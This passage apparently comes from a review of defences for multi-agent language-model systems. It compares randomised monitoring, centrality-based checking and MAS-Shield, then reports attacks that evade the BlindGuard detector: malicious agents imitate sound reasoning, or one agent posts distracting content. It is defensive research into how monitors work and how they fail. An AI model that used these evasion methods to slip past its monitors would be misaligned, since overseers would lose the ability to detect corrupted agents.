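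Alternating at random between the synthesiser and the verifier gives weaker protection against ordinary mistakes. It prevents about 45 failures per 1,000 runs, while checking the synthesiser every time prevents 75. An operator who faces both mistakes and attacks could still choose at random but check the synthesiser more often than the verifier. The operator can make the probabilities public but has to keep the choice for each run secret until the attacker has acted.

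Randomising a single monitor between two agents doesn't help if the attacker can corrupt both, because one is always unchecked. *Katz Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Positive Networks* (2026) addresses this problem for control systems by scoring possible monitors against every set of nodes that an attacker could control within a given budget. There are 1,140 such sets when the attacker controls three of 20 nodes. Applying this to language-model agents would require estimates of how each combination of corrupted agents affects the result, which can't be found by adding up the effects of single attacks.

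Randomness can also protect the monitors. Wang and colleagues' MAS-Shield, the defence that checks the most central 30% of agents, picks three small models at random to screen each message. If any of them flags it, a larger panel decides by majority vote. An attacker who controls some of the checkers therefore can't arrange in advance for them to screen a particular message. But MAS-Shield still uses a centrality ranking to choose which agents to check, so an attacker who knows the graph can work out which ones the first screening will skip.

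Hiding the monitors' positions does not help if attackers can fool the monitors. Miao and colleagues told malicious agents to imitate the reasoning behind the right answer while arguing for a wrong one. With BlindGuard in place, 21–28% of agents were wrong after three rounds, about the same as under the ordinary attack. In a second attack, one malicious agent wrote something irrelevant to draw attention away from the others. In the star network, 17% of agents were then wrong with BlindGuard and 36% without a defence. Neither attack involved repeatedly testing what the detector misses, so a persistent attacker might do better.
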